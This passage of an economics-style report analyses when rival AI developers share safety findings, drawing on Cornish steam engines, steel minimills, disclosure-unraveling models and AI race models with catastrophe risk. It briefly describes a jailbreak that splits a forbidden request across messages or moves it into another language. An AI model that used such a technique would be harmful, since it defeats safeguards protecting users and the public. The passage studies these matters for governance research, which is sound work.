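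More evidence survives from Cornwall, where copper and tin mines needed steam engines to pump out water. Coal came from Wales by sea and was expensive, so mine owners cared how much an engine burned. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, explains that they first relied on a patented design, James Watt's engine of 1769, which used much less coal than earlier ones. Watt's firm, Boulton & Watt, charged the mines a third of what they saved on coal, and had built 49 pumping engines in Cornwall by 1801. But it used the patent to stop Cornish engineers from developing their own improvements. When the patent expired in 1800, Cornish orders to the firm stopped.

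For the next ten years the mines enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which described the design, operation and performance of individual engines. They wanted to spread the best methods and make engineers compete. The journal measured performance by "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with 84 pounds of coal. Watt's engines had reached 26 million. William Pole, who published a treatise on Cornish engines in 1844, reported that since 1821 the average had risen from 28 million to over 50 million, and the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. The improvements were so gradual that he found it difficult to say who had made them.

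Cornish engineers also took out few patents. Richard Trevithick left others free to copy the high-pressure engine that became the basis of the Cornish design. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* reports that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38 percent up to 1812 to 0.89 percent between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers were making their greatest advances. Mine owners avoided patented engines. Most waited to install Arthur Woolf's compound engine until its patent expired in 1818. James Sims's compound engine, patented in 1841, attracted little interest even though it was the second-best performer in the *Reporter*.

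Openness suited almost everyone involved. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they benefited if any of those mines improved its engine. Engineers moved from job to job, and a good result in the journal helped them find the next one. Nobody understood the physics well enough to calculate the best design, so comparing many engines was a good way to find it.

In Stein's terms, θ was probably small, because a mine with cheaper pumping took little business from its neighbours. If θ in the earlier example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the cut-off rises from about 7 ideas to about 34. This could explain how a highly developed design spread through the whole district. Cornwall is therefore weak evidence about companies that compete for the same customers.

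Efficiency improved rapidly until about 1846, after which Cornish engineers ran into diminishing returns. The *Reporter* nevertheless continued until 1904. Several managers launched the journal together, so its beginning also differed from a cascade, in which one mine would have gone first and waited for others to follow.

Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* adds two American cases: mass-produced steel from 1866 to 1885 and personal computers from 1975 to 1985. In both, technical people openly discussed the technology while they were still developing it.

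### Steelmakers who traded know-how

The Cornish journal made information public. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied private exchanges, closer to Stein's conversations, among the about 40 American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at the four largest, at six chosen at random and at Quanex, which others in the industry had described as an exception. All except Quanex said they traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up its equipment.

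A typical trade began when an engineer with a problem called someone at another firm. The second engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept count of favours, but people felt strongly obliged to return them. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, let competitors visit its plant only if they let it visit theirs. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from minimills and that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, who normally kept secrets.

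To explain this, von Hippel supposes that each of two firms has a piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth *R* to a firm if the other firm also has it, and *R* + Δ*R* if it doesn't. If both trade, each earns 2*R*. If neither trades, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. So both are better off trading if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. For example, if *R* is 3 and Δ*R* is 1, each earns 6 by trading and 4 by not trading.

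But a firm that takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing in return earns 7 and leaves its rival with 3. In a single exchange, sharing lowers a firm's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section. The firms trade because they expect to need each other again.

Stein found that honesty requires ideas that build on one another, whereas much of the minimills' know-how consisted of finished solutions. Minimill engineers still had reason to be honest, because an engineer who received bad advice found out as soon as he used it and could refuse to help next time. Competitors can therefore exchange ideas honestly if they can check them quickly, or if they can improve on them and send the improvements back. They will find it much harder if they can do neither.

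Engineers stopped trading know-how when keeping it secret became more profitable. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally helped one another freely, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and resumed after the award. Competitors could have rediscovered most of the know-how themselves, but not before the deadline, so Δ*R* temporarily rose above *R*. Oil and chemical companies may prefer to sell or license very valuable know-how formally rather than trade it informally. These reports fit Stein's prediction that valuable ideas travel less freely, but they come from a small number of interviews.

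Companies did not always control what their engineers gave away. One minimill could roll a shape that no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce. It lost this advantage, to the fury of its sales department, when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

Trading can also spread know-how further than its original owner intended. Von Hippel points out that a firm can learn something from one competitor and trade it to another, and has a reason to do so quickly, while the information is still new to the second. Stein's model leaves this out because its firms pass ideas on only in the hope of improving them. Such trading could therefore spread a valuable idea past the cut-off in his model.

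Von Hippel suspects that Cleveland's ironmakers, too, traded their best knowledge privately and published only what no longer gave them an advantage. Written records would look much the same whether or not he is right. If he is, the historical evidence for open disclosure depends more on Cornwall, where competition between the mines was probably weak.

### Which safety findings are like Stein's ideas?

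Stein's reason for honesty applies best to findings that another developer can extend. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that splits a forbidden request across several messages. A competitor that hears of it might discover that it works even better in another language, and the first developer could then train its model to resist both versions. Tests for deceptive behaviour are similar, because another developer can try them on a different model and report where they fail.

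Other safety information gives the recipient little to build on. A warning about one attacker's accounts is useful, but it probably won't lead to a better warning in return. Developers might still exchange such warnings as steel engineers exchanged advice, since the recipient can often check a warning against its own records.

Information about hazards may spread even more easily. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies that shared what they knew about the dangers of dioxin, a kind of know-how that can benefit competitors when it spreads widely. An AI company may likewise gain nothing from being the only one to know about a danger, especially if a competitor's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation.

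In Stein's model, an idea's value is the commercial advantage it gives a firm, not the harm it prevents. A warning that AI models can help with a certain kind of weapon might avert a disaster but win no customers, so nothing in Stein's model would stop it from spreading widely. A monitoring method that made AI agents safer and more reliable could win many customers, so its inventor would have more reason to keep it secret. Stein's model also suggests that developers would share an early observation, such as an odd test result, more readily than a finished method for dealing with it, so recipients would have to repeat much of the work.

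Large AI developers sell similar general-purpose models, so they may have many customers in common. If *p* is 0.5 and β is 0.95, a customer overlap above 47.5 percent would prevent even two developers from sustaining a conversation. If they had only a 20 percent chance of building on each other's findings, the limit would be 19 percent. These quantities would be hard to measure for AI developers, but a group of close competitors could easily be above the limit for commercially useful ideas and below it for others.

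### Job changes, papers and larger groups

In Stein's model, a firm that withholds an idea can keep it secret permanently. AI researchers, however, change employers and take what they have learned with them. If a withheld idea has an even chance of reaching the competitor anyway after the conversation ends, withholding it protects only half as much profit, so a developer has less to lose by sharing it while it can still get something in return. With β = 0.95 and *p* = 0.5, two firms could then sustain an honest conversation with an overlap of up to about 64 percent, instead of 47.5 percent. In the line of firms with θ = 0.1, the cut-off would rise from about 7 ideas to about 12.

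Individual researchers may also have their own reasons to be open. Von Hippel suggests that engineers sometimes helped people at other firms partly to improve their chances of a job there, though revealing vital secrets would have made an engineer look like a bad hire. AI researchers may make the same calculation when they talk at a conference or decide what to put in a paper.

Published papers don't fit the model, because they reach every competitor at once instead of moving from one firm to the next. A company that publishes gives up its advantage over all of them, so Stein's reasoning implies that it should be more careful about publishing than about talking to one rival. But publishing builds its authors' reputations, as the *Reporter* did for Cornish engineers, and can help a company recruit. Companies probably consider an idea's commercial value when deciding whether to let their staff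 publish it. If so, published AI safety research could be a poor guide to what companies know, just as the journals of the 1860s may be a poor guide to what Cleveland's ironmakers knew.

Exchanges among several developers also work differently from a conversation between two. If a member of the six-company Frontier Model Forum tells the other five about a flaw, and each has an even chance of finding something to add, the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single recipient. But the sender also gives up its advantage over five competitors instead of one. A company that finds an improvement may stay quiet and wait for someone else to reply, since it will receive the others' improvements anyway. Two developers that test each other's models are closer to Stein's pair, because each knows who should answer.

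Developers may also think of the next idea without being told the previous one. If they test similar models, they are likely to find some of the same flaws independently. A developer that misled its competitors would then lose less, because they would still have findings to send it. Honest exchange would therefore depend more on whether recipients could check what they were told. They can check a jailbreak by trying it on their own models, but it is much harder to check another company's statement that it looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

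## Does one company's public disclosure put pressure on those that stay silent?

In a private exchange, a company gives information mainly to get some back. Public disclosure can spread without that incentive, because customers and investors can judge a company by what it leaves out. If three developers publish their results on a safety test and a fourth publishes nothing, a hospital choosing a model may suspect that the fourth did badly. The fourth then has a reason to publish, even if its rivals' results are of no use to it.

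The extreme version of this process is called unraveling. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each concluded that if the audience reads silence as bad news, every firm will disclose except perhaps the worst.

### From silence to full disclosure

Suppose each firm knows its own quality, such as its model's score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A firm can reveal its number or stay silent, but it cannot lie. The audience values a disclosing firm at its true quality, and a silent firm at the average quality of the firms the audience expects to stay silent.

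If the audience expected no firm to disclose, it would value a silent firm at 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. The value of a silent firm keeps halving until only a firm with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that full disclosure is the only equilibrium, because the best firm in any silent group is worth more than the group's average and would do better to disclose.

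These are steps in an argument, not a cascade of disclosures over time. An audience that has followed the argument to its end values silence at 0 from the start, so the firms all disclose at once. If the firms' qualities are unrelated, the audience learns nothing about one firm from another's disclosure, so one firm's disclosure doesn't change what the others gain from disclosing. Their choices are then neither strategic complements nor substitutes.

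One disclosure can lead to another if customers update their view of the developers that remain silent. Suppose customers know that five developers have qualities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but not which is which, and value each silent developer at the average of those still silent, which is 0.5 at first. If the best developer discloses, the average falls to 0.4, and the developer at 0.5, which had nothing to gain before, now gains 0.1 by disclosing. If the worst developer discloses first instead, the average rises to 0.6, and the gain to the developer at 0.7 falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In this example, a disclosure encourages others only if it comes from a developer that is better than the average silent one.

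### When disclosure is costly

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that unraveling stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as the expense of verifying a result or the help it gives competitors. Suppose the cost is 0.2 and a firm of quality *T* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing leaves it with *T* − 0.2. Silent firms have qualities between 0 and *T*, so the audience values each at the average, *T*/2. The two are equal when *T* = 0.4, so firms above 0.4 disclose, and the rest stay silent and get 0.2 each. The cut-off is twice the cost, so nobody discloses at a cost of 0.5 or more.

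Disclosure also makes firms poorer as a group. The audience's valuations average 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, because better information about the good firms lowers its opinion of the others. But 60 percent of firms pay 0.2 to disclose, which leaves the average firm with 0.38. Smith points out that firms would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, though other people may benefit from the information. This reverses the problem in Game A, where each firm withheld information although all would have gained from sharing. Here companies might welcome an industry-wide understanding to say nothing, which would harm their customers.

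Disclosure can also harm a firm more when the news is better. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very favourable news may lead an outsider to act against the firm, and in some equilibria firms disclose only moderate results. A developer might similarly hide its most impressive capability score if it expected the score to attract regulators.

### When a firm may have nothing to disclose

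Silence is less damaging if the audience can't tell whether a firm has any information. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. A firm that has run no test can't prove that it has no result, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that has none.

Let *u* be the chance that a firm has no information. Silent firms are then a mixture of uninformed firms, which average 0.5, and informed firms below the cut-off *T*, which average *T*/2. The audience values silence at

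[0.5*u* + (1 − *u*)*T* × *T*/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*T*].

An informed firm at the cut-off is indifferent, so this must equal *T*, which gives

*T* = √*u* / (1 + √*u*).

If half of firms have no information, informed firms stay silent when their quality is below a cut-off of 0.41. If only a tenth have none, the cut-off is still 0.24, so almost a quarter of informed firms stay silent. Even a 1 percent chance that a firm has no information lets the worst 9 percent of informed firms stay silent. Firms that have nothing to report are undervalued as a result. When they make up a tenth of all firms, their average quality is 0.5, but the audience values them at 0.24.

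### When one disclosure makes other firms' silence suspicious

When it is unclear what firms know, one firm's disclosure can also affect the rest. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) starts with cases in which firms seemed to disclose in herds. After Citibank announced how many of its Third World loans were in default, many other large banks did the same. After the waste company Chambers Development wrote off some of its spending on disposal arrangements, so did many of its competitors. Several insurers disclosed, one after another, what they might owe for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew.

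The model has two periods, and a firm that has information can disclose it in either. If one firm has information, the others probably do too, but what each firm has learned is unrelated to what the others have. A disclosure in the first period therefore makes the audience think the other firms are more likely to have information, without changing its view of what that information is. Silence becomes harder to attribute to a lack of information, so more of the other firms disclose in the second period.

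The formula for the cut-off shows how a longer chain of disclosures could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers have run a new safety test, and customers at first think there is a 50 percent chance that any silent developer has no result. That chance falls to 20 percent after the first disclosure, 10 percent after the second and 5 percent after the third. The example assumes that each developer considers only how customers currently value it.

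| Developer | Result | Value of silence when it decides | Gain from disclosing first | Gain from disclosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.21 | 0.02 |

These choices are strategic complements, and the chain is a cascade. It is fragile in the way Granovetter described. If developer 2 had a result of 0.30, it would stay silent, and developers 3 and 4 would have no reason to disclose.

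Each step in this chain harms the firms that stay silent, whereas sharing a fix does not. The value of a fifth developer with a result of 0.05 would fall from 0.41 to below 0.18, though it had done nothing. This violates the condition that Milgrom and Roberts needed for every firm to prefer more sharing, and it gives developers with bad results a motive to dissuade the first developer from publishing.

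### When bad news sets off a rush

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, instead assume that firms receive information at unrelated times, but that its content is related to outside news about the economy or the industry. They find that bad outside news can make firms announce their own information immediately, while good news slows them down.

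Bad news about an industry has two opposing effects on whether a firm discloses. It lowers the value of silence, so a firm with a mediocre result no longer has much to hide. But it also means that the firm's own result is probably worse. Acharya and colleagues show that if no firm could disclose before the news came out, these effects would cancel, and disclosure would be equally likely after good or bad news.

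The result changes when firms can disclose before the news arrives, because some will choose to wait. A firm that discloses early gives up the chance that good news will lead the audience to overvalue it, so firms with middling results wait. If the news is bad, they no longer have that chance, so they disclose.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, take the earlier firms, half of which have no information, and suppose outside news is equally likely to raise or lower every firm's quality by 0.2. An informed firm knows its final quality but not what the news will be, and it cares equally about its value before and after the news. In equilibrium, informed firms with quality above about 0.48 disclose before the news. If the news is bad, the value of a silent firm drops to 0.21, and every informed firm between 0.21 and 0.48 discloses at once. If the news is good, a silent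 firm is valued at about 0.62, and no other firm discloses.

One firm's disclosure can act as outside news for another. Acharya and colleagues sketch this extension for two firms and expect the same clustering, though they found the full equilibrium too difficult to compute. The firms' choices are then complements if the first firm discloses a bad result, which makes silence less valuable to the other and pushes it to disclose. They become substitutes if the result is good, because silence is then more valuable. In Dye and Sridharan's model, by contrast, good and bad disclosures have the same effect on other firms.

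Applied to AI, the two models have different implications for who should disclose first. If a developer publishes a good result on a test that its rivals have probably also run, Dye and Sridharan's mechanism puts pressure on them to disclose, but the mechanism of Acharya and colleagues reduces that pressure by improving the industry's image. If the developer publishes a serious failure, both mechanisms put pressure on rivals to disclose. Acharya and colleagues also predict that firms will not disclose just before news whose date they know, because disclosing would raise their valuation for only a few days and they would lose the option of staying silent if the news is good. Developers might do the same before a scheduled government report on their AI models.

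### Do audiences distrust silence enough?

These models assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling stopped partway.

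The players' stated beliefs help to explain why. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and largely determined how much the senders withheld. The problem was that, without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, and senders took advantage of this.

Suppose again that firms' qualities range from 0 to 1 and disclosure is free, but half of the audience treats a silent firm as average while the other half reasons correctly. The trusting half values a silent firm at 0.5 and the sceptical half values it at *T*/2, so firms disclose if their quality is above one third. If only a fifth of the audience is trusting, the cut-off falls to one sixth. Sceptical customers can therefore get most firms to disclose, provided there are enough of them. But customers who never learn what a silent company was hiding get none of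 the feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the experiments.

Companies may also need practice at disclosing. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s. These companies needed money from distant investors but had no legal duty to report their earnings. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, a trusted financial newspaper, began a quarterly supplement that covered almost all of them. About 75 percent disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. The better companies among those still silent tended to disclose next, so the average quality of the silent group fell steadily.

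Bourveau and colleagues explain the delay by how many steps ahead companies reasoned. In the example with qualities from 0 to 1, a company that assumes its rivals disclose at random will disclose only if its quality is above 0.5. A company that expects its rivals to reason this way will disclose above 0.25, and so on. The model they fitted to the data implies that a substantial share of companies reasoned only a few steps ahead at first and went further in later supplements. The researchers accept that other theories of learning might fit the data equally well. In theory, companies go through all the steps at once, but these companies took twenty months.

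That case shows that silence can disappear without a mandate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one company's disclosure on another's. Seo (2020) studied that effect in *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*. Companies in an industry may all disclose more at the same time because something affected them all, so Seo used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating such common causes from the companies' influence on one another. Firms were more likely to disclose when more of their industry peers did, and this mattered more than most characteristics of the firm itself. The effect did not appear for disclosures over which firms had no discretion, which is what we would expect if peer influence is the cause. Smaller followers responded to industry leaders, but leaders did not respond to followers.

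Disclosure may spread for reasons other than investors' suspicion of silence. Seo found a stronger effect among firms that were less certain about their rivals' strategies, which suggests that a peer's disclosure encourages others to disclose partly by reducing that uncertainty. *Herd behavior in voluntary disclosure decisions*, a study of companies' forecasts of their own capital spending, finds a similar pattern and considers two further explanations. Managers may infer something from earlier disclosures, as in the informational cascades of the first section, or they may want to protect their reputation with investors. Of these three explanations, only reputation involves a penalty for silence. The field evidence is therefore stronger on whether disclosure spreads than on why.

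### What would have to be true of AI developers?

Conditions were unusually favourable for disclosure to put pressure on silent streetcar companies. The *Chronicle* worked to get accurate figures, so investors could believe them. The companies were very similar, and investors could compare them on one measure, earnings relative to invested capital, which accounted for 58 percent of the variation in how investors valued their shares. The newspaper's subscribers, not the companies, paid the direct costs of disclosure. The *Chronicle* also listed companies whose earnings it did not have, so readers could see which companies were silent.

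AI developers can make some claims credibly. An outsider can repeat a jailbreak test on a public model, but cannot easily check a report about an unreleased model or an incident inside the company. If a careless developer can falsely claim the same result as a careful one without being caught, the careful developer gains little by publishing, and its rivals' silence looks no worse.

Unraveling requires an audience that agrees on which results are good, and a common measure is harder to find for AI developers. Developers that choose their own tests can each publish the ones they do well on, and a customer who sees four different tests cannot rank the companies or tell which results are missing. Incident counts are even harder to interpret, because a developer that reports ten incidents may be more careless than one that reports two, or it may have looked harder for them.

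The audience must also believe that a silent developer has something to disclose. This is plausible for the results of a standard test that every developer runs before releasing a model. It is much less plausible for incidents, because a silent company may not have had any. The pressure to report incidents should therefore grow after one developer describes a failure that others have probably experienced. The incident disclosures of 2026, which a later section examines, may show whether this happens.

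Finally, customers or investors must care enough to penalise silence. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.2, firms with quality above 0.4 disclosed. If customers gave quality half as much weight when deciding what to pay, the cut-off would rise to 0.8, and at 40 percent of the original weight no firm would disclose. A buyer that chooses a model mainly for its price and ability to write code may not care if safety results are missing. Published transparency scores can make an omission visible, as the *Chronicle* did, but buyers may still ignore it.

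Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that public information about a company can lead it to disclose more voluntarily when investors also have private information. Trading by well-informed investors supports the share price of a good company that stays silent. If public information leads them to trade less on what they know privately, that support weakens and the company has more reason to disclose. In the usual models, by contrast, better outside information leaves the company less to reveal.

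Even when all these requirements are met, the pressure applies only to information that reflects on the company holding it. A developer that keeps quiet about an attacker's methods doesn't look less safe, because customers have no reason to connect its silence with the quality of its model. A developer under pressure to prove its model resists jailbreaks can publish a good score and keep the training method behind it secret.

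## How does a race for the lead change the decision to share?

Most of the models so far describe firms competing for customers. AI developers also compete to build the most capable system first, and one that fears losing may spend less time on safety. A developer that publishes a good test score while keeping its training method secret may reassure its customers, but its rivals can also learn from the score how close they are to catching up. Information about capabilities can therefore change how much risk rivals take, and shared safety methods can change how fast they are willing to develop AI.

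### Is it safer to know who is ahead?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser. *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 if the teams don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

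If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only with a safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

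If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks and strong teams, which are probably ahead, are more careful. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
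| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. But AI developers test their own models, so the last two columns are the ones to compare. When capabilities are secret, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, whereas when capabilities are public, one is likely whenever the teams are close. Both situations become rarer as μ rises, but the first does so faster, so a large μ reduces the risk more under secrecy. Openness is safer only when enmity (*e*) and μ are both low. With *e* at 0.5, μ has to be below about 1.67.

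In this model a team with a slightly higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With two competitors, the one whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

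In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when *m* is below 6 and less safe when it is above 6. Competitors that know they are close have a strong reason to cut safety in a decisive race, but little reason when luck matters more. If they don't know how close they are, their choices depend less on *m*. The cut-off of 6 would change with enmity and μ.

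Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low at first, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending far more money to speed up the work. If AI follows this pattern, revealing capabilities would become more dangerous as developers came to agree on how to build the most powerful systems.

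Two Cold War cases illustrate how the size of the gap matters. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production. The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind, and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, by contrast, revealed a real but small lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. The missile case does suggest that a boast nobody can verify may be worse than either secrecy or proof.

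Both models assume that someone else decides what the competitors know, but the payoffs suggest what the competitors would want. With two equally matched teams, each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is (1 − *e*/2) times the chance of avoiding a disaster. Before learning their own capabilities, both would therefore agree to whichever arrangement was safer. After learning them, a developer with a commanding lead would want its rivals to see that lead and stop competing, while one that is barely ahead would rather hide it.

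### When can two firms slow down together?

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, introduced in the first section, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond when the other speeds up.

A firm's capability grows by between 0 and 1 a year, where 1 is the most progress a firm can make in that time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises by *g* a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the hazard of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is a constant λ per year whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, however far above it is.

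Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits of exp(α*A* − β*B*) a year. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both advance at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both advance along the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at rate *g*(α − β), but there is no danger.

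Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For each 1 of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

- 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both firms pace,
- 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race from the threshold.

The hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. If α − β is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05 when *g* is 0.5 and 0.02 when *g* is 0.8. Faster safety progress lowers the cut-off because firms that pace give up less growth.

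Below this cut-off, pacing cannot last because joint racing is worth more. A firm that leaves the threshold and races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, since the rival can at most race too. At or above the cut-off, pacing is an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away expects its rival to chase it, and the resulting race is worth no more than pacing.

Racing may still be an equilibrium too. Suppose a firm has a small lead and its rival will race no matter what. By slowing to the threshold, the leader avoids a hazard of λ a year, but each year it gives up 1 − *g* of capability, which reduces its later profits at rate α. Slowing down alone therefore pays only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α. With invented values of α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.04, raising *g* takes the firms through all three of the model's regions:

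| *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most | Equilibria when λ is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Pacing only |

If *r* is 0.15, pacing in the middle row is worth 14.3 to each firm, while racing is worth only 11.1. But two firms that each expect the other to race will keep racing, as in a Stag Hunt.

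The firms must also start early enough. Firms already above the threshold have to pause while safety catches up, and they bear the hazard as they wait. In the middle row, the pause is worthwhile only if they are no more than about 1.8 years of full-speed progress above the threshold.

A more dangerous technology makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. With *g* at 0.5, firms that put the hazard at 0.04 have no equilibrium with pacing, while firms that put it at 0.06 do. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it. A shared incident report might therefore help them slow down if it raised their estimate, and could have the opposite effect if it lowered it.

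### The advantage of a hidden lead

A developer's newest models are usually internal, and rivals may not see them for months. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. Rivals cannot see the model until then, and it earns no profit and creates no risk. (An unreleased model could in fact cause harm inside the company, which this version leaves out.)

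Suppose both firms have promised to pace and one secretly goes to full speed. By the time its rival finds out, it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races as well, but it can only match the first firm's speed, so the lead is permanent. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable. With the values in the table's middle row and *r* at 0.15, but with different hazards, the longest delay at which pacing can survive is:

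| Hazard (λ) | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | About 4 months |
| 0.025 | About 22 months |
| 0.04 | Almost 9 years |

When the hazard is 0.06 or more, pacing is possible however long the delay. Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for pacing to be possible.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could commit to revealing its internal progress by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They give both firms the same delay, so they do not consider the case where only one reveals its progress, but their payoffs can be extended to cover it.

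Suppose λ is 0.025 and each firm hides its models for two years, slightly too long for them to sustain pacing. Racing is worth 13.3 to each firm. If one firm starts to reveal its progress, it can no longer cheat unnoticed, but its rival still can, so both keep racing and the gain from revealing is zero. If both reveal, they can pace, which is worth 14.3 to each. The gain from revealing rises from 0 to 1 when the rival reveals too, so the choices are strategic complements. With even a small cost of admitting evaluators, the game is a Stag Hunt, and neither firm wants to reveal alone.

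Openness was often harmful in the first two models because competitors that learned they were close could only respond by cutting safety. In this model they can also reward restraint and punish cheating, but only if they can keep observing a rival's progress. A single announcement of a strong unreleased AI model would reveal how close the race was, but it wouldn't let competitors check whether anyone had slowed down afterwards.

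Even when rivals can see a developer slowing down, they may not follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each also has a stake in the future that it keeps whether or not it wins. If one of *N* equally matched laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times that stake. If it is worth less, they speed up. The prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake with three laboratories and more than 15 times with five, so rivals in a larger group are more likely to respond by speeding up.

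### Would shared safety methods slow the race?

If developers share methods for controlling dangerous models and so raise *g*, the effect on pacing follows from the cut-offs already described. But Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as exogenous, meaning that neither firm can change it. They show what faster safety progress would do without examining whether a firm would contribute to it.

In a small extension of the model, the firms' decisions to share could become complementary, with each firm gaining more from sharing if the other also shares. Suppose λ is 0.03, *r* is 0.15, α − β is still 0.1, and *g* is 0.5 if neither firm shares its safety methods. Each firm that shares raises *g* by 0.15 and lowers its own payoff by 1. Pacing requires *g* to be at least 0.7, so both firms must share.

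| | Neither shares | One shares | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| What the firms can sustain | Racing | Racing | Pacing |
| Value before the cost of sharing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 |

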